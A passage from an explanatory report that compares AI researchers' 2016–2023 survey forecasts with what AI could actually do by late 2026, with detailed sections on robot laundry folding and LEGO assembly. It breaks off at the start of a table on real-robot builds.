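# Tasks AI researchers forecast for the mid-2020s that AI still cannot do reliably

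## The three surveys and the tasks that are now due

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires that ask machine-learning researchers when AI will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry, winning at poker, writing a school essay or proving a publishable theorem. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs it with academic collaborators. Results are available from three rounds, held in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first round is now ten years old, and many of the dates its respondents gave have arrived, so we can check which of those tasks machines can do.

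Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. No respondent saw all 32 tasks in the questionnaire. Each task went to a random subset of respondents, sometimes a small one. Thirty people gave dates for folding laundry, 35 for assembling LEGO, and 24 for playing the video game StarCraft 2.

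AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of the questions with a new sample from the same two conferences, and 738 people answered between June and August 2022. For the third round, in October 2023, the organisers wrote to authors from six publication venues, offered $50 for a completed survey, and heard from 2,778 people, about 15% of those they reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presented the 2022 and 2023 results in a journal in October 2025. Each respondent in 2023 considered four tasks, which gave each task around 250 estimates. The list had grown to 39 tasks, and the seven additions were mostly programming and machine-learning research jobs, along with wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

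There was also a fourth survey, in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led every round, said in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted in October 2025, that its results were "coming soon". They do not appear to be out as of early December 2026, so 2023 is still the latest round to compare with.

### What the researchers were predicting

The surveys asked when it would become "feasible" for a robot to fold shirts in a shop, not when one would do so. The definition of "feasible" is unusual, and it matters for every task on the list. A task counts as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", should it choose to. The instruction adds: "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

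Under this definition, a task can become feasible before anyone has done it. If a leading lab could have built a LEGO-assembling robot in ten months, starting in January 2024, then LEGO assembly was feasible in January 2024, even if the lab worked on something else and no such robot exists today. The definition is clearly meant to separate the state of the technology from what companies find worth paying for, and AI researchers presumably know more about the first.

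Forecasts of when a task will become feasible are easier to confirm than to refute. A public demonstration shows that the task is feasible, and suggests that it already was some months earlier. The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on who has been trying. If several well-funded companies have worked for years on a task with a large market and still fall short, that is fairly strong evidence that no lab could do it within a year. If hardly anyone has tried, the lack of a demonstration may only mean that nobody was interested. Robots that fold clothes are closer to the first case, and robots that race the best human runners through city streets are closer to the second.

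### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. The survey asked for these pairs in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

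The two framings ask for points on the same curve, so a consistent person would give matching answers to both. In all three rounds, however, the fixed-years framing produced later dates, sometimes much later. When the 2023 survey asked about machines that outperform humans at every task, the fixed-probabilities group reached even odds at 17 years and the fixed-years group at 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives another case from the same round, about automating the work of retail salespeople. About 85% of the people asked to name the year of even odds chose 2043 or sooner, but the median answer from those asked for the odds by 2043 was only 50%. Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues wrote in their paper on the 2016 round that the forecasting literature offered no clear guidance, so they averaged the two.

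To average them, the analysts first need a whole curve for each person. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, whose cumulative form starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. For each respondent a least-squares fit picks the member of the family that comes closest to the three points. Then, for every future year, the analysts take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. If F₁(t), F₂(t), … Fₙ(t) are the fitted curves for n respondents, the combined curve is

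F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) calls this combined curve the aggregate forecast. A task's 50% date is when F(t) reaches one half.

Two invented respondents, Ada and Ben, illustrate this. Ada gets the fixed-probabilities framing and answers 2 years for a 10% chance, 5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. Ben gets the fixed-years framing and answers 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve runs almost exactly through Ada's three points, and another passes within a percentage point or so of Ben's. At five years, Ada's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at about 7%, so the average of the two curves is roughly 29%. At ten years, they are at about 90% and 21%, so the average is 55%. The average crosses 50% at about eight and a half years.

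The combined 50% date is well short of twelve and a half years, the midpoint between Ada's 5 and Ben's 20. Ada puts the chance that the task is feasible by the combined date at 83%, while Ben puts it at 17%. A 50% date therefore summarises the forecasts of a group that may have disagreed widely, rather than reporting what a typical researcher believed.

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A two-parameter curve cannot in general pass through three points, and where the gamma fits badly, it tends to match two of them and miss the third. But replacing it with curves that pass through all three points barely changed the combined forecast for human-level AI. The averaging method matters more, and taking the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean gives a noticeably different curve. Adamczewski prefers the median but reports very low confidence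 that it is an improvement. The dates below use the original method, since those are the forecasts the surveys published.

### The list

The supplementary tables of the 2016 paper give each task's 50% point in years, and the figure for folding laundry is 5.6. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, so its midpoint is the end of May, and 5.6 years after that is in the first days of January 2022.

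In this report, a task is due if its 50% date in the 2016 survey falls before the end of 2026, and nearly due if it falls in 2027 or 2028. By the same arithmetic, 21 tasks are due and 5 are nearly due. Grace and colleagues counted 20 tasks within ten years. The twenty-first is explaining a machine's moves in a computer game. Its forecast of 10.2 years is just past their cut-off, but the date still falls in August 2026.

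The last column gives approximate 2023 forecasts, because the 2023 paper plots its dates on a chart, sorted from earliest to latest, and prints figures for only a few. Two of those figures are enough to give each task a range. Fine-tuning a language model (training an existing one further for some purpose) had at least even odds by 2028, so every task before it on the chart did too. Only six of the 39 tasks were more than ten years away, and none of those are in this table, so the tasks after fine-tuning fall between about 2028 and 2033.

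| Task | Years from mid-2016 | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Due** | | | |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 3.0 | June 2019 | by 2028 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | January 2020 | by 2028 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 5.6 | January 2022 | 2028–2033 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 6.0 | June 2022 | by 2028 |
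| Learn to sort lists far longer than those in training | 6.2 | August 2022 | 2028–2033 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 | January 2023 | by 2028 |
| Answer factoid questions using the web, better than an expert | 7.2 | August 2023 | by 2028 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 | March 2024 | by 2028 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8.0 | June 2024 | by 2028 |
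| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 8.2 | August 2024 | by 2028 |
| Write Python for simple algorithms from examples | 8.2 | August 2024 | by 2028 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | October 2024 | 2028–2033 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | March 2025 | 2028–2033 |
| Read text aloud indistinguishably from a voice actor | 9.0 | June 2025 | by 2028 |
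| Recognise an object after seeing one image of it | 9.4 | October 2025 | 2028–2033 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 9.6 | January 2026 | by 2028 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 9.8 | March 2026 | by 2028 |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 10.0 | June 2026 | by 2028 |
| Answer well where no definite answer exists | 10.0 | June 2026 | by 2028 |
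| Group images of unseen kinds of object | 10 or less | June 2026 at the latest | by 2028 |
| Explain a machine's game moves to a layman | 10.2 | August 2026 | 2028–2033 |
| **Nearly due** | | | |
| Imitate a particular artist in a new song | 10.8 | March 2027 | by 2028 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | October 2027 | 2028–2033 |
| Rebuild a scene from video and show it from a new angle | 11.6 | January 2028 | 2028–2033 |
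| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | March 2028 | 2028–2033 |
| Play a random new computer game like a novice within 10 minutes | 12.4 | October 2028 | 2028–2033 |

The date for grouping images is an upper limit, inferred from the count of 20 tasks within ten years. The months in the other rows come from arithmetic and look more exact than they are. With a few dozen respondents per task and a framing effect of the size described above, a difference of half a year between two rows is not meaningful, but a gap of several years is more meaningful. If AI still could not do either the laundry or the history essay task in December 2026, the laundry forecast would be almost five years past its even-odds date and the essay forecast less than one year past. Since these are even-odds dates, even perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect about half the tasks to miss them.

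Six of the 32 original tasks had 50% dates after 2028, and AI may already have done some of them early. The dates were 2031 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, 2033 for translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document, and 2034 for beating the best Go players after no more practice games than those players have had. The other three dates were much later: 2049 for writing a bestselling work of fiction, 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and around the end of 2059 for routinely proving publishable theorems.

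The surveys also asked about whole occupations. The table leaves these out because they set a different test, in which a machine must do the entire job better and more cheaply than a human worker. None was due by the end of 2026 either. The earliest forecast was 2027, for truck drivers, followed by 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons.

### How the dates moved after 2016

Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the rounds and found that 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys than in 2016, while 3 had earlier ones. The three exceptions seem to be the most distant items on the original list, so the forecasts moved closer together. The dates for the bestseller and the Putnam competition moved from around 2050 to within ten years of 2023. The date for publishable theorems moved from 2059 to about 2045, based on the 22 years that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024)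 give in the preprint of the same paper.

Part of the slippage is an artefact of the survey method. Respondents give a number of years from the day they answer, and the fitted curve starts at zero on that day, so the method cannot produce a date in the past. The organisers kept every 2016 task on the list whether or not they thought AI had already managed it. A respondent in October 2023 who believed machines had been winning at poker for years could answer no lower than "zero years", which becomes October 2023 and counts as later than January 2020. Four of the compared tasks (Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft) had dates from the 2016 survey that had passed or were just passing when the 2022 survey went out, so their new dates were bound to be later.

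The artefact cannot explain the other changes. The forecast date for LEGO assembly was still more than two years away when the 2022 survey opened, yet it moved from 2024 to around 2028 or later. The laundry forecast could have fallen to "zero years", but it went from 5.6 years in 2016 to roughly five to ten years in 2023. The expansion from two venues to six probably doesn't explain the changes either, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences and those from the newer venues gave laundry forecasts within about three weeks of each other. The simplest explanation is that researchers saw that AI still couldn't do these tasks and moved their forecasts back.

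Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the drift partly reversed. Of the 32 shared tasks, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. The 2022 dates were on average about a year later than those in the table's last column, though individual tasks differed by a couple of years either way. The bestselling novel moved earlier by the most, while StarCraft and LEGO had among the largest shifts later.

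### Three levels of success

Whether AI "can" do one of these tasks depends on how strictly one defines the word. Much of the disagreement about robots in particular comes from people using stricter or looser definitions, so this report separates its verdicts into three levels of strictness.

A task is *demonstrated* if a machine has done it at least once in public, even if its builders chose the conditions or the result fell short of the survey's standard. It is *met as worded* if a machine has done it to that standard, including any comparison with human speed or skill. It is *robust* if machines repeatedly meet the wording across the ordinary range of conditions, without a human stepping in.

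The survey's laundry task requires folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A video of a robot slowly folding one towel would be a demonstration. A robot would meet the survey's wording if it folded a mixed pile of shirts and trousers as neatly and quickly as that employee. Its performance would be robust only if such robots could keep this up through ordinary working days, with whatever heaps of garments customers left.

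The middle level is the fair test of the forecasts, because the researchers were predicting when AI could do the task as the survey described it, and nobody asked them when a robot would be dependable. But most people mean the third level when they ask whether a machine can do a job, and AI can reach the middle level on a task years before it reaches the third.

The gap between the levels depends on how an item is worded. "Any LEGO set" already covers a wide range of conditions, so a machine that truly met that standard would be close to robust. The same is true of the translation item, which covers most types of text and most popular languages. The poker item names only one tournament, so a program good enough to win it would satisfy the wording even if it played nothing else. Some items also set their standard by the best humans alive and others by a novice or a typical employee, so a machine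 that fails one item can be far more impressive than a machine that passes another.

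## Folding laundry as fast as a shop employee

The 2016 forecast gave AI even odds of folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" by the start of 2022. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 90% gave a median answer of ten years, according to Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's short-term forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities. That ten-year period ended in mid-2026. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI could not yet do the task. Robots have become much better at folding since then, but mostly not much faster.

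The item requires a machine to fold clothes as neatly and quickly as someone who does it as part of a job, and who is presumably quicker and tidier than most people at home. It is otherwise lenient, since it allows any machine, however specialised, and doesn't specify the garments or how crumpled they are. The natural reading is the mixture that shoppers leave behind, such as T-shirts, jeans, sweaters and shirts with buttons.

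### Why cloth is hard for a robot

Six numbers are enough to describe a mug's position and orientation, and the mug keeps its shape when a robot lifts it. A crumpled T-shirt can't be described with a short list of numbers because any part of it can bend independently. A robot will practically never see the same heap twice, and lifting one corner changes the shape of the rest of the shirt.

The first difficulty is picking a garment out of a pile. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out that a sleeve may lie under another garment, or a pair of trousers may be twisted around a towel. A gripper reaching into such a pile can close on nothing or on several layers at once. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on training robots by trial and error, counts both as failures in its laundry task. It also penalises a robot that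 repeatedly shakes a garment or starts folding it before it is flat.

Next the robot has to find the shirt's edges, which are hidden when the shirt is crumpled. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a robot folds printed shirts on a patterned tablecloth. The robot must tell the shirt from the background, find an edge it can grip, and work out from the shirt's outline which folds it has already made. One recurring failure was that the robot repeated an action after the shirt had already reached the intended state. Flattening the shirt can also take many attempts. The model in the *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) completed nearly 90% of its folding trials, but the trials had no overall time limit, so the robot could keep searching for corners.

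Small errors carry forward. Each fold lines up edges set by the previous one, so a hem that starts two centimetres off is still off at the end, under more layers. A person feels the fabric slip and tightens their grip without thinking, but a robot with cameras and no touch sensors in its grippers has to see the slip, and its own arm often blocks the view.

Better general-purpose AI has not yet helped much. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested how well leading models control robots in simulation. They succeeded at 77% of tasks that involved passing an object between hands and 74% of those that involved screwing or twisting, but only 36% of those that involved cloth. The four strongest models all failed to fold a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally, and Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it. Top-tier models beat middle-tier ones by at least 35 percentage points at both assembly and picking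 up and placing objects, but by only 3 points at handling cloth. These models do not specialize in folding, so the results are weak evidence about the best laundry robots, but they suggest that progress in chatbots won't automatically carry over to cloth.

### How robots learn to fold

Most of the leading folding robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up. It combines Gemma 3, an open Google model already trained to connect pictures with text, with a smaller network that generates the motion. Images come from a camera between the robot's two arms and one on each wrist. The model produces joint angles and gripper commands in short sequences, at 50 steps per second.

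Most of the training data come from people who steer robot arms remotely through a task while the system records the camera images and the arms' movements. The network learns to reproduce those movements. Amin and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of such demonstrations, from many tasks and many kinds of robot, before specialising it in laundry.

When a robot that only copies demonstrations makes a slightly wrong movement, it leaves the shirt in a state that no demonstrator produced. Its next movement is then worse, and the errors compound. Such a robot can also be no better than its operators, who are clumsy and slow when they work through remote-controlled pincers. So the researchers then let the robot practise, while a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and may take over to correct a mistake.

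A second network, the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until the garment is folded. Its output V is that number with a minus sign, so V rises towards zero as the job nears completion. Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large fixed penalty. For a stretch of N steps starting at time t, with r as the points for each step, the advantage is

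A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V_{t+N} − V_t

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs another 60 seconds, or 3,000 steps. One second later it predicts 57 seconds, or 2,850 steps. The advantage is −50 − 2,850 + 3,000 = 100, so that second of work moved the predicted finish two seconds earlier. If a sleeve slips instead and the prediction jumps to 70 seconds, the advantage is −550.

The researchers then retrain the model on all the data, good and bad, with a text label on each movement. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the value is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is operating, its software supplies the positive label, so the model generates movements like those that had that label in training.

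Robots improve quickly with this practice. Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts on four robots, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle once. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of garments folded per hour rose by half over the two rounds. In *ReCal-VLA* (2026), ten rounds of practice on a real robot raised the success rate for folding a T-shirt from 58% to 86%. When a learned simulation replaced most of that practice, the success rate reached 84% with only 44 attempts on the real robot.

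People can also record demonstrations without a robot. Sunday, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, has volunteers do housework in sensor gloves that cost about $200 and closely match the hands of its robot, Memo, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Memo then practises on the company's own test rigs. Folding skill can also transfer between robots to some extent. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. The model succeeded with 80% of T-shirts, about as well as experienced operators did on their first try with that robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

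### Reliability in laundries and homes

Companies have published many videos of robots folding clothes, but viewers can't tell how many attempts a clip took or under what conditions it was filmed, as Tony Zhao, chief executive of the robotics company Sunday, complained to Business Insider. There are now quite a few trials that report counts, which are more useful.

Robots do best with flat, uniform items. Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, ran its system for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an outside assessment of robot capabilities. At a commercial laundry, its robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Heise reported that Dyna's machines also work in hotels for up to 16 hours a day. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported in December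 that a robot from Gobano Robotics, a French start-up, worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, pulling white towels from a heap and folding them with a 99.5% success rate.

Clothes are harder to fold. Amin and colleagues trained their model on 11 types of item, including jeans, socks, skirts and underwear, and tested it on button-up shirts, one of the hardest, with a limit of 500 seconds. Practice more than doubled the number of shirts folded per hour and roughly halved the failures, but this was the only task in which the final model's success rate stayed below about 90%. Epoch AI puts Physical Intelligence's success rate at 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and notes that someone has to button the shirts first.

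The same company's models also run Weave Robotics' robots in a San Francisco laundromat, where they fold whatever customers bring in. Remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Weave's engineers say in a post by Physical Intelligence (2026) that adding Weave's own data to the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. The robot worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), which leaves almost five minutes of every hour to a human.

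The robotics company Sunday has the strongest results with clothes in private homes. In July 2026, Sunday reported a 99.1% success rate on laundry in homes that its robot, Memo, had not seen in training. According to Humanoid.guide, the tests included inside-out trousers, 8XL shirts, baby clothes, and garments that someone knocked to the floor halfway through a fold. That autumn, the company placed Memo in 20 homes chosen from its waiting list. Over several weeks, the robot did 121 folding jobs, handled 1,860 garments, and worked without remote operation 99.8% of the time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. That percentage measures working time rather than correct folds, but it is far better than anything available two years ago and makes laundry an outlier among household tasks.

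Robots are much less dependable when the chores vary. In September 2026 the humanoid-robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the model had never seen, on jobs such as folding towels, making beds and picking things up. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reported that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The same robot, trained on the same task data but without the broad pre-training, succeeded in 9%. Epoch AI gives a similar average, about 52%, for difficult manual tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted, such as turning a key in a lock. Epoch AI found no robot that had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. Warehouse robots that unload boxes or pick items succeed more than 99% of the time, but they work in places that their owners can arrange around them.

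### How much slower than a person

Good figures for human folding speed are scarce. Michigan Public (2022) cites a dry-cleaning company's estimate of about 20 minutes for an average household load. If a load holds 40 items, which is a guess, that is 30 seconds per item. A shop employee is probably faster.

By early 2026 Dyna's improved model was folding about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. That is three times as long as the household estimate, and six times as long as a shop employee takes if the employee needs only 15 seconds. Electronics360 (2026) reported that Weave's stationary home robot, Isaac 0, takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, which is 1.5 to 4.5 times the 20-minute estimate if the loads are of similar size. Physical Intelligence's model ran for more than two hours in a new home, and Epoch AI reports that the company's model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new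 home. If both figures describe the same session, each item took about two and a half minutes.

The comparisons with human workers fall steeply as the items get less uniform:

| Robot and item | Speed as a share of human speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gobano, white towels | 68% | DeGeurin |
| Dyna, napkins | about 60% | Epoch AI |
| Weave Isaac 0, household laundry | 22–67% | calculated from Electronics360 and Michigan Public |
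| Physical Intelligence and Figure, towels | about 20% | Epoch AI |
| Physical Intelligence, jeans | 10% or less | Epoch AI |
| Physical Intelligence, inside-out T-shirt | about 5% | Epoch AI |

Even the better numbers are somewhat suspect. Dyna's 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person takes about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold is elaborate.

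Since 2022, folding speed has also improved less than how long robots can run, how rarely they fail and how many kinds of clothing they can handle. That year, a team from Berkeley and Germany built SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with 93% success, when earlier robots had managed three to six. Dyna's 40 shirts an hour, more than three years later, is barely faster. Researchers have not demanded much speed, either. *DeMaVLA* (2026) allows five minutes per item in its household folding test, and a robot can be ten times slower than a person under Epoch AI's definition of the task.

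Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realtime-VLA V2* why the robots are slow and how much of the slowness engineers can remove. Operators move slowly when they record demonstrations because the equipment limits them and feedback arrives late, and the trained model learns their slow pace. Playing the model's movements faster causes problems. In the researchers' setup, an image was already 88 milliseconds old when the computer received it, and the arm trailed its commands by another 150 milliseconds. At triple speed, the arm travels three times as far during that delay. When the researchers ran a shirt-folding model at one, two and three times its normal speed, the operator had to intervene far more often at the higher speeds, mostly while the robot was folding the sleeves.

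Most of the motion still worked at the higher speed, though. Yang and colleagues gave an operator a throttle, recorded when the operator slowed the robot down, and trained a small model to do the same. With this model and smoother arm control, the robot folded a shirt at close to human speed. But unlike a shop employee, the human in this comparison had been told to keep a comfortable pace and to copy the robot's style of movement, which ruled out the finger work that makes people quick.

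### Could a leading lab do it within a year?

The task can count as feasible before anyone has built a machine that does it, and there is a serious argument that a leading lab could build one in time.

Separate groups have already solved most parts of the problem. Sunday's robot Memo handles mixed clothing in strangers' homes and rarely needs help, and Yang and colleagues found a way to remove much of the delay from folding a shirt. Both had modest resources for the field. Sunday's funding round this year raised $165 million, which is far less than the budgets of the largest AI labs. The item also allows specialised hardware, which the LEGO item rules out. According to IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries*, VELUM, a system from the Munich start-up Sewts, feeds 500 to 600 textiles an hour into folding machines, or one every six or seven seconds. A rich lab could combine Sunday's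 training methods with faster arms and grippers made for fabric, add a table that helps to flatten the garment, and train the robot on a shop's limited range of stock. A few hundred attempts can raise a success rate by tens of percentage points, so a year leaves time for substantial improvement.

凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that start-ups working on laundry, including Figure, Sunday, Weave and 1X, have raised billions of dollars between them, yet some of their robots still need several minutes to fold one garment. The Japanese company behind Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate showed its machine at trade fairs for years but never delivered one. VELUM's speed is for loading towels and sheets, not folding them.

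Commercial laundries need speed because their customers pay for throughput, yet Gobano's robot, which folds one kind of white towel all day, reaches only 68% of a worker's pace. Companies' lack of interest in speed may explain why home robots are slow, since owners can leave them running, but it doesn't explain the slow pace in laundries. To match a shop employee, a robot would have to fold harder items, such as jeans and buttoned shirts, and do it faster. Yang and colleagues' sleeve failures show how these two demands conflict. Neatness is also less settled than the success rates imply, since a fold that satisfies a householder may not be good enough for a shop display.

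The case against is stronger, because no robot has folded mixed clothing at anything like the speed of a shop employee, as the item is worded. AI has demonstrated laundry folding many times, and its folding of towels in commercial laundries is close to robust, though slower than a worker's. The task was clearly not feasible in January 2022, some months before SpeedFolding reached 30 to 40 garments an hour. It is a closer call in December 2026, but a lab that started now would probably still fall short after a year, mainly on speed. A timed contest between a robot and a few shop workers, using the same unsorted pile of clothes, would settle most of the doubt, but nobody seems to have published one.

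## Assembling any LEGO set from its instructions

In 2016, AI researchers gave even odds that by October 2024 a robot with "non-specialized robotics hardware" could build any LEGO set if it had the pieces and the instructions. To show respondents where the field stood, Grace and colleagues cited a 2016 system that could join single large LEGO pieces. Two years past the forecast date, robots still build only small structures from a few kinds of plain brick.

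Unlike the laundry item, this one sets no speed and makes no comparison with people, so a robot could meet it even if it took far longer than a child would. The task is difficult mostly because the robot must be able to assemble any set. Sets range from a few dozen pieces to more than 10,000, and besides bricks they contain hinges, gears, axles, stickers and sometimes string. The hardware condition also seems to exclude machines designed around LEGO bricks.

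### Reading the manual

LEGO instructions have almost no words. Each picture shows the structure after one step, and the builder compares it with the previous picture to work out which pieces to add and where. *JARVIS* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether general-purpose AI models can work out these steps and carry them out. It is probably the closest published test to the survey item, although its robot arm and bricks are simulated. The AI model receives a section of a picture manual, a partly built structure and the loose bricks. It writes short programs to move the arm and checks the result through an overhead camera before continuing.

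Nine AI models attempted 50 tasks, each requiring them to add between 1 and 29 bricks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at reading the manual, but it correctly identified only 25% of the required steps. Even with extra 3D information about the scene, the smallest average position error was 17 mm, or about two studs on a real brick. The best overall score was 17.4 out of 100, under lenient rules that gave partial credit for any brick placed within 5 cm of its target, which is more than the length of an ordinary eight-stud brick (3.2 cm).

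Most of those AI models were at least a year old by December 2026. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on simulated LEGO building, with 10 to 30 cases for each combination of model and control software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50% of cases with OpenAI's Codex software, but in only 10% with a different program. Claude Opus 5 reached 25% at best. In the failures, bricks often overlapped without locking together, and the models could not see gaps of about a millimetre even from several camera angles.

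Most researchers who work with real robots avoid the manual by giving the robot a 3D file of the finished model. *BrickCraft* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from the complete structure and removes one brick at a time. It allows a removal only if the gripper has room, the cameras can see the brick, and the remaining structure stays up. Reversing the sequence gives the building order. It is debatable whether a 3D file counts as "instructions", which most naturally means the booklet in the box.

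### Picking up a brick and pressing it home

A person tips out the bags and searches the pile for each piece. The leading robots also skip this search. BrickCraft's bricks sit on rails at fixed positions, sorted by colour and shape, and in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025) the bricks start on the building plate. Warehouse robots already pick mixed goods very reliably, so a lab could perhaps solve this problem, but the smallest LEGO pieces are under a centimetre across and may lie beneath hundreds of others.

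Gripping is awkward because ordinary robot fingers need space on both sides of a brick and block the camera's view of it. Liu, Sun and Liu (2023), in *A Lightweight and Transferable Design for Robust LEGO Manipulation*, avoided the problem with a purpose-built tool at the end of the arm and reached a 100% success rate at handling bricks. Tang, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Eye-in-Finger*, put a camera inside the tool's tip, which raised the largest calibration error the robot could tolerate from 0.4 mm to 2.0 mm.

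These tools snap onto LEGO studs, so they hardly count as "non-specialized" hardware. A lenient judge might accept a custom fingertip on an ordinary industrial arm, but that fingertip would be little use for handling stickers or string.

Once the brick is in place, the robot has to press hard enough to lock it without breaking the model. BrickCraft uses an ordinary two-fingered gripper and Duplo, LEGO's range for toddlers, whose bricks are twice as long, wide and tall as standard ones. In one test, it attached 90% of bricks correctly when it had force readings from the arm. Without them, it sometimes let go before the brick had locked, and the success rate fell to 67.5%. Overhanging parts are harder. *BrickCraft-Duo* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested five such placements with one arm, and the structure came apart in all 20 trials. When a second arm held the structure, the robot succeeded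 in 75% of trials.

Software can predict when the second arm is necessary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Product*, describe a program that looks for a set of forces that would keep every brick still, and then gives each brick a stability score

s = (F − D) / F

where F is the most friction that a joint between bricks can supply and D is the largest friction force acting on this brick. A brick with a score near 1 is secure, and one with a score of 0 will come loose. To test a planned push, the program adds an imaginary 1 kg brick at that spot. If the structure would then fail, the program checks whether support from the other arm would save it, by adding a second imaginary brick that weighs minus 1 kg.

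### How errors compound

If each piece takes one step and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of assembling n pieces without an error is pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, the chance for a 1,000-piece set is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

| Success per step | 100 pieces without error | 1,000 pieces without error | Expected errors in 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | practically never | 30 |
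| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

To have an even chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set, a robot needs a success rate of about 99.93% per step. The top row is close to BrickCraft-Duo's best result, which was 126 of 130 steps (about 97%) on its three longest designs after extra training.

Real errors are not independent. In BrickCraft, failures tended to come late in a build because slightly loose joints accumulated and made each further brick harder to attach. The simple formula therefore overestimates the chance of finishing a long build.

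But an error does no lasting harm if the robot notices and repairs it. If the robot repairs a fraction r of its failed steps, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). A robot with 97% success per step would need to repair about 98% of its errors to have an even chance of assembling a 1,000-piece set correctly.

Robots are getting better at noticing errors. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) identifies undetected errors, such as failing to grasp or release a brick, as a major source of failure. To catch them, it uses a classifier that checks the fingertip camera's image after each pick and placement.

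AI is much weaker at repair. *JARVIS* reports that when 25 partly completed tasks were disturbed, the AI's attempts to recover raised the average score only from 54.7 to 55.1. Dai and colleagues counted four of GPT-6's six responses to such accidents as successful recoveries, and five of Claude Opus 5's eleven. In one failure, Opus 5 retrieved a base brick that had flipped over, put it back upside down, and kept adding layers to it.

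### What real robots have built

| System | Size of builds | Hardware | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
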